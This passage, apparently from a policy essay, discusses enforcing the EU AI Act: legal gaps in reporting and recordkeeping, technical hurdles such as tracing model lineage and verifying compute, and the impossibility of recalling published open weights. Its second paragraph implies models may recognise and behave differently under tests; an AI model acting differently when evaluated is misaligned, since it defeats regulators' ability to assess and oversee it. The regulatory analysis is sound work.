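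Several other difficulties need new legal rules, which are harder to obtain because the EU has just spent a year simplifying and delaying parts of the Act. Lawmakers could require firms to record which model version each product uses, protect customers from retaliation when they complain, and state clearly that reporting duties cover accidents during testing. If OpenAI or Anthropic challenged a fine, a court might settle the question about testing accidents before lawmakers do.

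Neither funding nor legislation can guarantee a solution to the technical problems. Investigators need better ways to identify which earlier models a model was derived from, confirm how much compute went into it, and test it in conditions it can't distinguish from ordinary use. Officials can already do the first two in part by comparing weights and computing bills, so more research would probably help. Tests may become harder to disguise as models improve.

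Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. International agreements might help European officials collect a fine from a developer in China, but the officials still couldn't delete the copies on other people's machines. To prevent harm from open-weight models, a regulator has to check the developer's tests before the weights are published, but the AI Act doesn't require the developer to wait for that check.
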